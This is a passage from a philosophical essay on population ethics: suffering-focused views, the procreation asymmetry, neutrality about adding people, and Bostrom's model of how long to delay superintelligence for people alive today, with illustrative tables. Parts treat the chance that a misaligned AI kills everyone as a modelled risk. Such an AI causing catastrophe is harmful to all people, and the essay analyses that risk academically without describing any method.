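Others revise the theory. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, replaces the theory's hedonistic account of value with one based on needs, so that it no longer implies a duty to end all sentient life. Even painless killing plausibly frustrates the needs of people who want to live. But people who never exist have no needs to frustrate, so if only frustrated needs count, it is still hard to explain why there should be future generations.

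### Giving suffering more weight

Most suffering-focused views give happiness some positive value. Prioritarianism, for example, holds that a gain in welfare matters more when the person who receives it is worse off. The value of an outcome is f(w₁) + … + f(w_N), where wᵢ is the lifetime welfare of person i, f rises with welfare but ever more slowly, and f(0) = 0. A life at −10 therefore takes away more value than a life at +10 adds, which makes prioritarians more pessimistic about the future than supporters of the total view. But because f applies to whole lifetimes, prioritarianism gives no extra weight to an hour of agony in a life that is good overall.

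Other views give extra weight to the suffering itself, wherever it occurs. Suppose a unit of suffering counts k times as much as a unit of happiness. In the illustrative model, survival brings an expected 8,910 units of happiness and 1,850 of suffering, so its expected value is 8,910 − 1,850k.

| Weight on suffering, k | Value of survival (illustrative model) | Probability of the bad future above which survival is a loss |
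|---|---|---|
| 1 (total view) | +7,060 | 40% |
| 2 | +5,210 | 24% |
| 5 | −340 | 9.6% |
| 10 | −9,590 | 3.4% |
| 20 | −28,090 | a loss even at 0% |

The sign changes when k is about 4.8. Once k exceeds 19.8, even the mixed future, in which 99 per cent of people flourish, is worse than extinction.

Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, discusses views that in practice mainly recommend making bad outcomes less likely. He estimates that a view belongs in this group if preventing extreme suffering is perhaps 100 or 1,000 times as important as creating the best possible happiness. His figures are not on the same scale as those in the table, because he compares extremes while the model uses ordinary units. As he says, such a ratio means little until someone specifies which suffering they are comparing with which happiness, and presumably nobody alive has felt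 the extremes that future minds might reach.

### Suffering that no happiness can outweigh

A threshold view instead holds that happiness can outweigh ordinary suffering, but that some lives are so terrible that no number of happy ones could make up for them. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) derives this view from premises that seem much more modest.

His first premise is that some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living. His second is that enough of these slightly bad lives can outweigh any number of happy ones. He also assumes that any two populations are comparable, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to how the options rank (the average view denies this last assumption).

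If the first premise is true, a single tortured life must be worse than any number of slightly bad ones. Suppose instead that one tortured life were no worse than a thousand slightly bad ones. Then two would be no worse than two thousand, and ten billion would be no worse than ten trillion, which contradicts the first premise. The same contradiction follows if any other number replaces the thousand. By the second premise, some number of slightly bad lives would outweigh a trillion people in bliss. One tortured life is worse than that number of slightly bad lives, so it outweighs the trillion happy people as well.

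On the threshold view, if even one such life lies ahead, it would be better if nobody else were ever born. Mogensen thinks this is less damaging than Smart's objection to the strict view, for two reasons. The threshold could be so low that perhaps nobody will ever live a life below it. The threshold view also only ranks outcomes, so it is compatible with a duty to preserve humanity that has some other source. In the illustrative model, the mixed future contains ten billion lives at −50, and the sign of survival's value depends on whether −50 is below the threshold.

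A low threshold gives less protection than it seems to, because the future could be so large. Even without the assumption that all populations are comparable, the argument shows that some number of tortured lives outweighs any amount of happiness. Suppose that number is ten billion. By one estimate, the expected number of future people is 10²⁸. Each person's chance of a tortured life would then have to be below one in a billion billion to keep the expected number of such lives under ten billion.

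Mogensen does not endorse the threshold view, and he doubts the most popular direct argument for it. In Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", a city's happiness depends on the misery of one imprisoned child, and many readers feel that no amount of happiness could justify this. Mogensen suspects that they object to what the citizens do to the child. He imagines instead that she is in a far-off country, suffering from causes unrelated to the city, and that rescuing her would destroy the city's happiness. In that case, he no longer feels that the happiness is too little to justify leaving her there.

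Avoiding the conclusion requires rejecting a premise. Someone who holds the total view will reject the first and accept that enough slightly bad lives are worse than ten billion tortured ones. Lexical total utilitarians, who assign each life a higher and a lower number, reject the second because they hold that no quantity of slightly bad lives can outweigh a life that contains higher goods. Mogensen suggests that the verdict on extinction is itself a reason to reconsider both options.

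### Catastrophes that only delay space settlement

On these views, the size of the future matters even more than its average quality. As far as anyone knows, all suffering now occurs on Earth. Gloor argues that things could become astronomically worse if humans or their successors settled space, even if most of the settlers were happy. His definition of an s-risk includes a vast future in which 99 per cent of individuals are very well off and 1 per cent suffer greatly, the same proportions as in the illustrative model's mixed future. Human extinction would make space settlement, and the suffering it might bring, much less likely.

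Gloor thinks it is unclear whether suffering-focused altruists should regret successes in preventing pandemics or nuclear war, because most such catastrophes would not stop space settlement. (Extinction caused by AI is a separate problem, since the AI might settle space itself.) Some people would probably survive even a very large nuclear war, and their descendants could rebuild. A shortage of fossil fuels would slow them down, but the delay would hardly matter because galaxies last for billions of years. Gloor puts the chance that a large biological or nuclear catastrophe would only delay settlement at roughly 80 to 93 per cent. He based this estimate on conversations with researchers who had studied the question, and admits that he had not thought about it in much detail himself.

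Gloor infers that preventing all these catastrophes would make space settlement 10 to 20 per cent more likely. This estimate is too high unless a catastrophe is otherwise certain. If the chance of a catastrophe were 10 per cent, prevention would raise the probability of settlement by at most 2 percentage points.

The quality of the rebuilt civilisation is a consideration on the other side. After a collapse, people might have harsher values or live among more hostile states, and they might race each other to build dangerous technology. But a slower recovery could spread power more evenly, and a society that had been civilised for longer by the time it reached our level of technology might be wiser, or just more conformist. Gloor thinks it more likely than not that things would be worse the second time, but he isn't confident.

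Let d be the chance that a catastrophe only delays settlement, and suppose that the rebuilt civilisation would cause r times as much suffering as ours. Expected future suffering after a catastrophe is then d × r times what it would have been without one, so preventing the catastrophe reduces expected suffering exactly when r is greater than 1/d.

| Chance that settlement is only delayed, d | How much worse the rebuilt civilisation must be | Required chance of the bad future after rebuilding (illustrative model; 10% without a catastrophe) |
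|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25% | 13.4% |
| 93% | 8% | 11.0% |

A modest decline in values would therefore be enough for even a strict negative utilitarian to favour preventing the catastrophe. The total view also favours prevention, so the sign would be the same on both views. Gloor tentatively judges that the decline would be too small, but he doesn't quantify it, so his estimate of d can't determine the sign.

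Side effects of prevention could also outweigh the suffering it adds. Countries that cooperate against pandemics may find it easier to cooperate over AI, and a more stable world is less prone to arms races. These benefits would arise even if no catastrophe had been coming. Suppose again that the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent, that d is 80 per cent, and that a rebuilt civilisation would be no worse than ours. Prevention then raises expected suffering by about 2 per cent, and cooperation that made the future about 2 per cent less harmful would cancel this out.

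Gloor concludes that preventing these catastrophes is an unpromising way to reduce suffering, and that some efforts to prevent them may increase it. He is slightly more confident that projects would be harmful on balance if their only effect were to help civilisation recover after a collapse. Such projects would make space settlement more likely, and the settlers might have worse values than ours. But real projects seldom have only one effect. Research on emergency foods, for example, might not change whether civilisation recovers, but might let survivors rebuild from a higher base, which could make the new civilisation safer.

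Brauner and Grosse-Holz expected humanity to relieve more suffering elsewhere in the universe than it caused. Gloor calls a failure to relieve such suffering an s-risk "by omission", and worries about it less than about the suffering that space settlers might cause. The observable universe looks empty, so there may be nobody to rescue. A rescue would also require compassionate people to be firmly in control of the future, whereas settlers could cause enormous suffering through indifference alone. Gloor is much more pessimistic than Brauner and Grosse-Holz about what settlers would do. He thinks settlement is about forty times as likely to lead to a future with far less happiness as to one close to paradise.

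### Why suffering-focused writers oppose raising extinction risk

Gloor says that people with these views should not increase the risk of extinction, and other suffering-focused writers agree. Their reasons include the danger of causing a catastrophe short of extinction, damage to their own cause, cooperation with people who have other values, and moral uncertainty. It matters whether these reasons follow from the concern for suffering itself, because a person who cared only about suffering would not be moved by a reason from some other part of morality.

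A strict negative utilitarian can fully accept Gloor's argument that a catastrophe short of extinction could increase suffering. Gloor estimates that a disaster large enough to threaten humanity would most likely leave survivors, who would suffer through the collapse and might then found a crueller civilisation that settled space anyway. The argument is weakened by uncertainty about whether a rebuilt civilisation would be crueller than ours, but the collapse itself would undoubtedly cause suffering.

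Damage to the cause is also an internal reason. If the public came to associate reducing suffering with wanting to end humanity, people who worked on reducing suffering would lose allies and influence, and so would prevent less of it. Knutsson similarly argues that both negative utilitarians and supporters of the total view have strong tactical reasons to accommodate what other people want, because this improves their chances of achieving at least their most important goals. These reasons count heavily against plots, threats and public advocacy, but they depend on other people being around to respond, so they give no reason against an act that ended humanity at once.

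Knutsson describes one argument that would apply even then. A very large universe probably contains many agents who reason much as we do and face similar choices. If someone overrides everyone else's wishes for the sake of their own values, that is evidence that similar agents elsewhere will do the same, and some of those agents will have values that lead to terrible suffering. The argument appeals only to suffering, but it requires a decision theory in which a choice can matter as evidence about distant agents it does not affect. Many philosophers reject such theories.

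Another suggested answer is that good negative utilitarians would train themselves never to consider killing, since people with firm rules tend to do better by any standard than people who calculate. Knutsson considers this incomplete because the best disposition for most people may not be the best one for a president or a dictator, and because the theory would still imply that the killing was right if it minimised suffering.

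Moral uncertainty, by contrast, gives a reason for survival from outside suffering-focused views. Someone who gives some credence to the total view has a reason not to risk an enormous loss by its standards, though someone certain of negative utilitarianism does not. DiGiovanni reports a related argument from William MacAskill that humanity should survive to keep its options open. Later generations could think about ethics for much longer, and could still decide against settling space if they concluded that suffering matters most. Gloor replies that this option exists only if careful and compassionate people end up in control, which is when suffering-focused ethics is least needed, because they will avoid most of the worst futures anyway. He worries more about futures in which nobody like that is in control. He accepts that keeping options open strengthens the case for survival somewhat,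 especially for people who find views such as the total view fairly plausible.

Gloor's most basic objection to pursuing extinction also rests on something other than suffering. He thinks morality includes both care for others, which can give priority to suffering, and a duty to respect their life goals, which rules out working towards extinction because most people want humanity to go on. Anyone who accepts both has a principled objection to raising extinction risk, but their morality then includes more than a concern for suffering.

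None of this is a case for spending money on extinction prevention. Gloor accepts such work as part of a fair compromise with people who value a large future, but recommends that suffering-focused altruists put their own effort into reducing s-risks, partly to offset the harm a larger future might do.

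## Does extinction matter if adding happy people is neutral?

Someone who rejects negative utilitarianism can still doubt that having no future people would be a loss. Narveson's slogan is that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. In *Should We Value Population?*, Broome (2005) calls this the intuition of neutrality. He shares it but concludes that it is mistaken.

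Broome points out how much everyday policy depends on the view that adding happy people is neutral. A safer road saves people who go on to have children, grandchildren and later descendants. These descendants' total welfare will generally far exceed that of the people saved, yet economists who put a value on road safety routinely ignore it. Scarce resources can't explain this, because people who survive accidents use resources too, and we still favour saving them. In an earlier paper, Broome imagines a couple who could have a happy child but stay childless because they expect their own lives to go better that way. Few people would think that the couple act wrongly, or even that they have any reason to have the child.

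Hardly anyone, however, is neutral about adding miserable people. The procreation asymmetry therefore holds that creating miserable people is bad, while creating happy people is neutral. In *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, Thomas (2019) explains the usual motivation for this view in terms of complaints. If we create someone who will have a miserable life, that person has a complaint against us, but if we decline to create someone who would have been happy, there is nobody to complain.

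### How the asymmetry seems to favour extinction

In 2004 the philosopher Nils Holtug argued that the asymmetry makes extinction preferable. Suppose the last generation of humans could choose whether to have children, and would be equally happy either way. If they had children, a few of their billions of descendants would surely be miserable. That misery would count against creating the descendants, while "the happiness of the rest would count for nothing".

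In the illustrative model, the miserable lives have a total welfare of −500 in the mixed future and −14,000 in the bad future. On Holtug's reasoning, the value of survival is therefore 0.9 × (−500) + 0.1 × (−14,000) = −1,850. Negative utilitarianism gives the same figure, but only because the model's happy lives contain no suffering. Any suffering in those lives would lower the negative utilitarian figure but not Holtug's, because the asymmetry counts only lives that are bad overall.

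Mogensen (2021), in *Do not go gentle*, replies that the argument has an unstated premise: combining something bad with something neutral is always bad overall. Johann Frick named this the decomposition principle. It would be simple arithmetic if "neutral" meant "worth zero", but Broome showed that it can't mean that.

### What "neutral" can mean

Suppose that Afryea exists in each of three outcomes and Beom-seok in only two of them. The numbers are lifetime welfare.

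| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | never exists |
| B | 5 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 6 |

If adding a happy person leaves the world exactly as good as before, then B and C are both exactly as good as A, and therefore as good as each other. But C is better for Beom-seok and no worse for Afryea, so C must be better than B. At most one level of welfare can make adding a person exactly as good as not adding them. A view with such a level is a critical-level view, whereas the intuition of neutrality covers a wide range of levels.

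Defenders of neutrality therefore need "neutral" to mean that the larger population is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as the smaller one. Some career choices seem to be like this. A person may find that neither law nor music is the better life for them, and that a slightly higher salary in law doesn't change this. If the two had been exactly equal, the higher salary would have made law better. This interpretation removes the contradiction, because B and C can both be neutral compared with A while C is better than B.

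But neutral additions can now cancel losses. In another of Broome's examples, Beom-seok's existence comes with a cost to Afryea.

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| D | 5 | never exists |
| E | 5 | 1 |
| F | 4 | 4 |

F is better than E, since the same two people exist in both and F has more total welfare, equally shared. Neutrality implies that E is not worse than D. But if F were worse than D, E would be too, because E is worse than F. So F is not worse than D, even though the only differences are that Afryea is worse off in F and a neutral life has been added. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy", because it is "able to swallow up bad things and neutralize them".

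Anyone who accepts the asymmetry therefore has a strong reason to reject the decomposition principle, on which Holtug's argument depends. Tomi Francis modified Broome's example to show this directly for miserable lives.

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 5 | never exists | never exists |
| H | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| I | 5 | −1 | 5 |

Outcome I is plausibly better than outcome H, because Csaba has four more units of welfare than in H and Beom-seok has only two fewer. Neutrality implies that outcome G is not better than H, so G can't be better than I either. Adding one miserable life and one happy life to G, which produces I, therefore does not make the outcome worse.

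The same reasoning applies to the mixed future in the illustrative model. It has more total welfare than a future in which the same 1,000 billion people all have welfare +1 (9,400 against 1,000), so someone who ranks outcomes for a fixed group of people by their total will prefer it. Extinction is not better than the +1 future, and therefore not better than the mixed future. People who think that no gain to others could compensate for ten billion lives at −50 will deny that the mixed future is better than the +1 future, but then their case for extinction depends on a suffering-focused view as well as the asymmetry. The argument does not apply to the bad future, which contains no happy lives to offset the miserable ones.

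### Neutral lives can cancel goods as well

Adding neutral lives can offset something good as well as something bad. Mogensen compares a world in which Afryea lives alone at welfare 5 with one in which she has 6 and Beom-seok exists at 1. The second world seems to contain a gain and a neutral addition. But a third world, with both people at 5, would be better than the second, and neutrality implies that it is not better than the first. So the second can't be better than the first either.

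This makes it difficult to say even that a catastrophe which killed everyone would be bad. Suppose the illustrative model also includes eight billion living people, that extinction would cost each of them 5 units of welfare, or 40 billion in all, and that the mixed future is certain if humanity survives. Survival then gives present and future people together 9,440 billion more units than extinction. Now suppose there is a third outcome, in which everyone alive today dies as early as in the catastrophe but leaves successors, and all 1,000 billion future people have welfare +10. This outcome has 10,000 billion more units than extinction. It contains the same people as survival, so it is better than survival on a fixed-population total. But it differs from extinction only by the addition of happy people, so it is not better than extinction. Survival therefore isn't better than extinction either,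 even though it saves eight billion lives.

Broome's own example is global warming, which he expects to kill tens of millions of people and to change how many people are born later. The intuition of neutrality was supposed to let us set aside the change in population and condemn the killing. If neutrality is greedy, the change in population could cancel the badness of the deaths. Broome thinks we should give up the intuition, at least as a claim about which outcomes are better. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, replies that it can be defended if we interpret it correctly, and several other philosophers would rather give up the decomposition principle.

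Mogensen has since argued in an online debate, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), that neutrality even undermines the other half of the asymmetry. He credited the argument to Thomas and perhaps Francis. In the table, each column after the first represents a possible person.

| Outcome | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
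| J | 5 | −2 | never exists | never exists |
| K | 5 | never exists | 2 | 2 |
| L | 5 | 2 | 2 | never exists |
| M | 5 | −2 | 7 | never exists |

K and L contain the same number of people at the same levels, so they seem equally good. M is better than L, because the same people exist in both and M has the higher total. M must then be better than K. But M is just J with a happy person added, so neutrality implies that M is not better than J. It follows that K is not better than J. In other words, it would not be better to have two happy people instead of one miserable one, which Mogensen finds absurd. (His version had 6 where the table has 7. That makes the totals of L and M equal, and he needs M's to be higher.)

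One solution is to let the ranking of two outcomes depend on what else is available. Frick has proposed this for cases like Broome's. If D and F are the only options, D is better, since everyone in F is worse off than everyone in D. If D and E are the only options, E is not worse. But when all three are available, choosing E is unjust to Beom-seok, who could have had 4 instead of 1, and this injustice makes E worse than D. Mogensen objects that outcomes can occur without anyone choosing them, in which case there are no options for the ranking to depend on. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, replied that he would compare any set of outcomes by the same rules, whether or not anyone chose among them. His answer is consistent, but it requires giving up the assumption that adding a third outcome can't change which of two others is better.

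### Benatar's argument against being born

The philosopher David Benatar reaches a more extreme conclusion than Holtug. He thinks that coming into existence always harms the person on balance, and that it would be better if there were no more conscious life. His argument applies something like the procreation asymmetry within a single life. He claims that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to benefit from it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. He concludes that existing has disadvantages compared with never existing, and no advantages.

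Mogensen argues that the conclusion doesn't follow from these claims, whether or not they are true. Suppose Davina would live for two periods, with welfare 5 in the first and −1 in the second. On these claims, her suffering counts against the life, and her pleasure is neutral compared with never existing. Benatar needs the decomposition principle again to infer that the life is bad for her overall.

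Benatar also has reason to reject the claim that never existing is better than Davina's original life. He says we should be indifferent between never existing and a life with welfare 1 in both periods and no suffering. Davina's original life seems better than that life, because its four extra units in the first period outweigh the two she loses in the second. So if never existing were better than her original life, it would also be better than the life without suffering, which Benatar denies. He could avoid this conclusion only by denying that it is ever better for someone to accept pain at one time for the sake of greater happiness at another.

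Refuting Benatar's argument does not show that the asymmetry is correct. Belshaw (2024), in *Anti-Natalism and the Asymmetry*, disagrees with Benatar but thinks there is no stable middle position between requiring people to start good lives and forbidding it. He finds the case for forbidding it stronger than it first appears.

### Whether humanity has value of its own

The asymmetry allows for reasons for humanity to survive that have nothing to do with adding happy lives. According to Fanciullo, Frick holds that humanity has "final" value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, like natural wonders, great works of art and cultures. Someone who responds properly to that value will be disposed to ensure that humanity survives.

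This gives a reason to prevent extinction that doesn't grow with the number of future people, so it supports survival without supporting the largest possible population. Mogensen agrees that a view like this is consistent with the asymmetry, provided we don't expect too many future lives to be miserable. But he worries that greedy neutrality could cancel out humanity's value too. That would be hard to avoid if large enough gains in welfare could make up for the loss of whatever makes humanity valuable. If they could not, the argument about Afryea and Beom-seok would not apply here, because it relies on trading one good against another.

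If the aim is to conserve something valuable that already exists, radically altered descendants might not count as humanity. A future full of emulated minds could then be a success on the total view without preserving what Frick wants to conserve.

### Which people count

Presentism avoids the puzzles about neutral lives by not counting future people at all. On this view, extinction is bad because of what it does to people now alive. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reaches a similar result from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if people could reasonably object to the principles that permit it. She considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong. Her view excludes two of them, that millions of people would never be born and that rational life and civilisation would be lost. The two that count are the suffering or death of existing people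 and the psychological trauma that extinction would cause them. Whether extinction is wrong therefore depends on how it happens. A plague that killed everyone would be a terrible wrong, but there might be nothing wrong with extinction if everyone freely and contentedly chose to have no children.

Necessitarianism is less restrictive than presentism because it counts everyone who will exist whichever option we choose, including people not yet born. If a child will be born next year whatever we do, a policy that poisons her drinking water is bad on necessitarianism but neutral on presentism. But neither view counts the misery of someone who would not otherwise have existed, so both reject the part of the asymmetry that almost everybody accepts, that it is bad to create miserable people.

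Necessitarianism also covers far fewer people than it seems. Derek Parfit observed that small changes to how people live affect who meets whom and when they conceive children. After a few generations, a major policy will have changed the identity of nearly everyone. This creates the non-identity problem. If a policy leaves people in 2300 badly off, but they would never have existed without it, it is hard to say whom it has harmed. Necessitarianism implies that it has harmed none of them. The philosopher William MacAskill raised this difficulty when St Jules argued that we should improve the lives of our descendants, since almost anything we do now will change who those descendants are.

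St Jules replied that "wide" person-affecting views can still compare different people. On these views, if Alice would have a better life than Bob, creating Alice is better than creating Bob, but that doesn't make creating either of them better than creating neither. "Narrow" views compare only how the same person fares under each option.

### Thomas's theory of the asymmetry

Thomas tries to turn these ideas into a theory precise enough to use. He asks what we ought to choose, which may differ from which outcome is better. In one of the simple cases he starts with, Adam has welfare 10 whatever we do, and we can add Eve and Cain with good lives and Abel with a life at −1. A theory based only on complaints would forbid this, since Abel would have a complaint and nobody would have one if we added no one. Thomas prefers to say that we may add all three. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher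 Joshua Gert between reasons that require an action and reasons that merely justify it. The happiness of Eve and Cain can't require us to create them, but it can justify creating a group that includes Abel.

In another case all three would have good lives, but creating them would reduce Adam's welfare from 10 to 9. "Hard" views forbid this and "soft" views permit it. Thomas works out a wide, hard view in most detail, because he thinks it is probably the most popular kind. To choose between two options on that view, one adds up three quantities:

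- the difference in total welfare for people who exist under both options;
- the difference in welfare for people who exist under only one option, comparing equal numbers on each side;
- the welfare of any extra people in the larger population, but only if it is negative.

This view avoids greedy neutrality. In Broome's example, we ought to choose D over F, because Afryea has one unit less welfare in F and Beom-seok's good life adds nothing. We ought to choose F over E, which has the same people and less welfare. Yet we may choose either D or E, so "ought to choose" is not transitive. Gains also still count, so if Afryea gains a unit when Beom-seok comes to exist, we ought to choose the larger population. With more than two options, the lack of transitivity can make it unclear what to choose. Thomas suggests using methods from voting theory, where majority preferences can also form cycles.

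Standard expected utility theory assumes transitivity, so Thomas needs another way to deal with risk. He starts from three principles, each of which allows a change that doesn't affect the verdict. First, we can swap what happens to a person between equally likely states, such as heads and tails, if we make the same swap under both options. Second, we can swap the positions of two people within a state, again under both options. Third, we can multiply everyone by the same number. Thomas proves that, given these principles, a theory's verdicts about risk-free options determine its verdicts about risky ones. For the wide, hard view, we replace numbers of people and total welfare with their expected values.

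In the illustrative model, survival adds 1,000 billion people with an expected total welfare of +7,060. Because that total is positive, it has no weight on Thomas's theory, and the value of survival depends only on how it affects people now alive. If the chance of the bad future rose above about 40 per cent, the expected total would be negative and would count against survival. The threshold is the same on the total view, but below it the added people's welfare counts as an enormous gain.

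The calculation treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone is miserable much like a certainty that a tenth of people are miserable. Someone who thinks the first case is worse, because a whole civilisation shares one fate, will want to reject at least one of the three principles.

### Preventing extinction and improving future lives

Thomas uses another case to show how much depends on identity. Suppose we can replace three people with slightly good lives with three different people with much better ones, but doing so would make Adam slightly worse off. A wide view can require the replacement, but a narrow view forbids it, because Adam would have a complaint and the people with slightly good lives would not. If the first three people's lives would be slightly bad instead, nearly every version of the asymmetry can favour replacing them, since their complaints could easily outweigh Adam's.

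The table shows the value, under each of these views, of moving one percentage point of probability in the illustrative model. The figures leave out people now alive. Views that count all the welfare of a fixed group are assumed to rank outcomes by that group's total welfare.

| View | Extinction to survival | Bad to mixed future, same people in both | Bad to mixed future, different people in each |
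|---|---|---|---|
| Presentism | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Necessitarianism | 0 | +234 | 0 |
| Asymmetry as Holtug reads it (narrow) | −18.5 | +234 | +135 |
| Thomas's wide, hard view | 0 | +234 | +234 |

Under greedy neutrality, the first column has no number because survival is neither better nor worse than extinction. If we also treat people's identities as irrelevant, as in Mogensen's four-outcome argument, the value in each of the other two columns is +234.

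Including the eight billion people alive today adds 0.4 to each figure in the first column, if each of them would lose 5 units through extinction. That is enough to make preventing extinction good on presentism, necessitarianism and Thomas's view, but on Holtug's reading the total is still −18.1. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes "equivalence" views, on which the badness of extinction depends entirely on how it happens, from "further-loss" views, on which the absence of later generations is also a loss. If a misaligned AI killed everyone, the killing would be bad on the first three person-affecting views, but the absence of later generations would not be a further loss.

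Preventing extinction would save billions of people, but far more could live in the future if we survive, so St Jules thinks it is better to work on how their lives will go. In the model, on Thomas's view, moving a point of probability from the bad future to the mixed one is worth 585 times as much as moving a point from extinction to survival. But the ratio comes from invented numbers, and it would matter little if improving the far future were thousands of times harder than preventing a catastrophe. Thomas more cautiously recommends reducing the number and severity of bad future lives. Many versions of the asymmetry would require the present generation to make sacrifices for that, even though hard versions forbid sacrifices merely to create more happy people.

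## Should advanced AI be delayed if only people alive today count?

On presentism, the view that only people who already exist count, it would be terrible if AI killed everyone. But almost everyone alive today will die within a century anyway, and advanced AI might prevent many of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. Presentists have a serious reason not to postpone it to make it safer, because some of the people who count will die while they wait.

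Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates how long a delay in building superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities, would be best for people alive today. He helped develop the total-view case for preventing extinction, but here he sets future generations aside and considers only the life expectancy of people now alive. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient than like Russian roulette, the comparison other writers have made.

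### Launching now or never

The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Suppose that superintelligence would keep everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07 per cent a year. People could then expect to live for roughly 1/0.0007, or 1,400, more years. Let x be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately. Launching now gives each person (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years, and never launching gives them 40, so launching raises life expectancy if

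(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, that is, if x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

If AI medicine would only raise the remaining 40 years to 60, the threshold falls to 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent.

For the general rule, let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence and m₁ the chance after a successful launch. If these stay constant, people can expect to live for 1/m₀ and 1/m₁ years. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching now is better than never launching if (1 − x) × q₁/m₁ is greater than q₀/m₀, which means

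x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀).

If life after the launch is twice as good, the threshold rises from 33 to 67 per cent in the 60-year case but only from 97.1 to 98.6 per cent in the 1,400-year case.

These thresholds assume that everyone gets the longer life. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got it. Average life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours, and the tolerable risk would be about one in 80,000. The rule also compares only launching now with never launching. If the risk today is 90 per cent, launching now might be better than never launching, but waiting until the risk falls to 10 per cent might be much better still.

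### How long to wait

Bostrom's timing model adds that third option. Let p be the probability that a launch today would kill everyone, and suppose that safety research makes p fall at a proportional rate r per year. During a year of waiting, a fraction m₀ of people die, and each of them loses a (1 − p) chance of a very long life. In return, the risk at launch falls by about r × p. The year of waiting is also a year lived, which is worth a fraction m₁ of the long life. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

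r × p > m₀(1 − p) − m₁,

and people alive today do best if the launch happens once p has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If the risk starts at p₀, the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if this is negative. The table shows the results when m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Delay if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
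|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The published table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A reader who rebuilt the model found the mistake.)

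In the model, the best delay is longest when the initial risk is high and safety research makes slow but real progress. If progress is fast, a year or two is enough, and if there is hardly any, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. Even when waiting is best, the risk remaining at launch can be high. If research reduces the risk by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when there is still a 19 per cent chance that everyone will die.

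The basic model treats a year of life as equally valuable whenever it comes and however many years the person has already lived. Bostrom relaxes these assumptions one at a time. The next table shows the results when risk falls by 10 per cent a year. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Assumption | Delay if risk starts at 20% | Delay if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years |
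| People discount future years at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | none | 6.7 years |
| Extra years have diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting lengthens the delay because it reduces the value of the distant centuries that a successful launch would add more than the value of the next few decades. If life after the launch would be good enough, though, discounting shortens the delay, because impatient people want to reach the better life sooner. A better life after the launch also shortens the delay, but only up to a point. With the same discount rate and rate of progress, waiting would be best whenever the risk was above 34 per cent, even if life afterwards would be infinitely good, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

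The last row assumes that people are cautious about gambling with their lifespan. Few would toss a coin to decide whether they die now or live twice as long. Bostrom uses a curve from health economics on which twice as many quality-adjusted, discounted years are worth only about 1.67 times as much. Researchers estimated such curves from choices about ordinary lifespans, so it is unknown whether the curves hold for a life of 1,400 years.

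### The young, the old and the worst off

People alive today don't all have the same interest in delay. A healthy 20-year-old's chance of dying is already as low as it would be after a successful launch in the model. She loses almost nothing by waiting a year, so the delay is worthwhile for her if it makes the launch even slightly safer. An 80-year-old might have a 5 per cent chance of dying in that year. If the risk from AI is already low, he gains from the delay only if it cuts that risk by nearly five percentage points. Presentists add up everyone's gains and losses, so the delay with the best total may be much too long for the 80-year-old and too short for the 20-year-old.

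Prioritarians give more weight to people who are worse off, and Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if the launch goes wrong, and many of them won't live long enough to benefit from a later one. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, even though their populations are younger.

This assumes that an old person with little time left is worse off than a young one, though the old person has already had far more life. Bostrom replies with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a genetic disease that will kill them at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. He thinks their claims to the dose are about equally strong, which suggests that years already lived don't count against the older one.

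Bostrom also considers the "full cup" view, on which life beyond about 70 adds little. The young would then have the most to lose from a failed launch and the strongest claim to protection, and the best delay would be significantly longer. He suspects that people find this view attractive because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it does not settle whether a person's tenth decade matters as much as their third.

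### A short pause at the end

Safety research may not advance at a steady rate. Until a highly capable system exists, researchers have to work on weaker ones and hope that their methods carry over. Once it exists, they can study it directly and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns.

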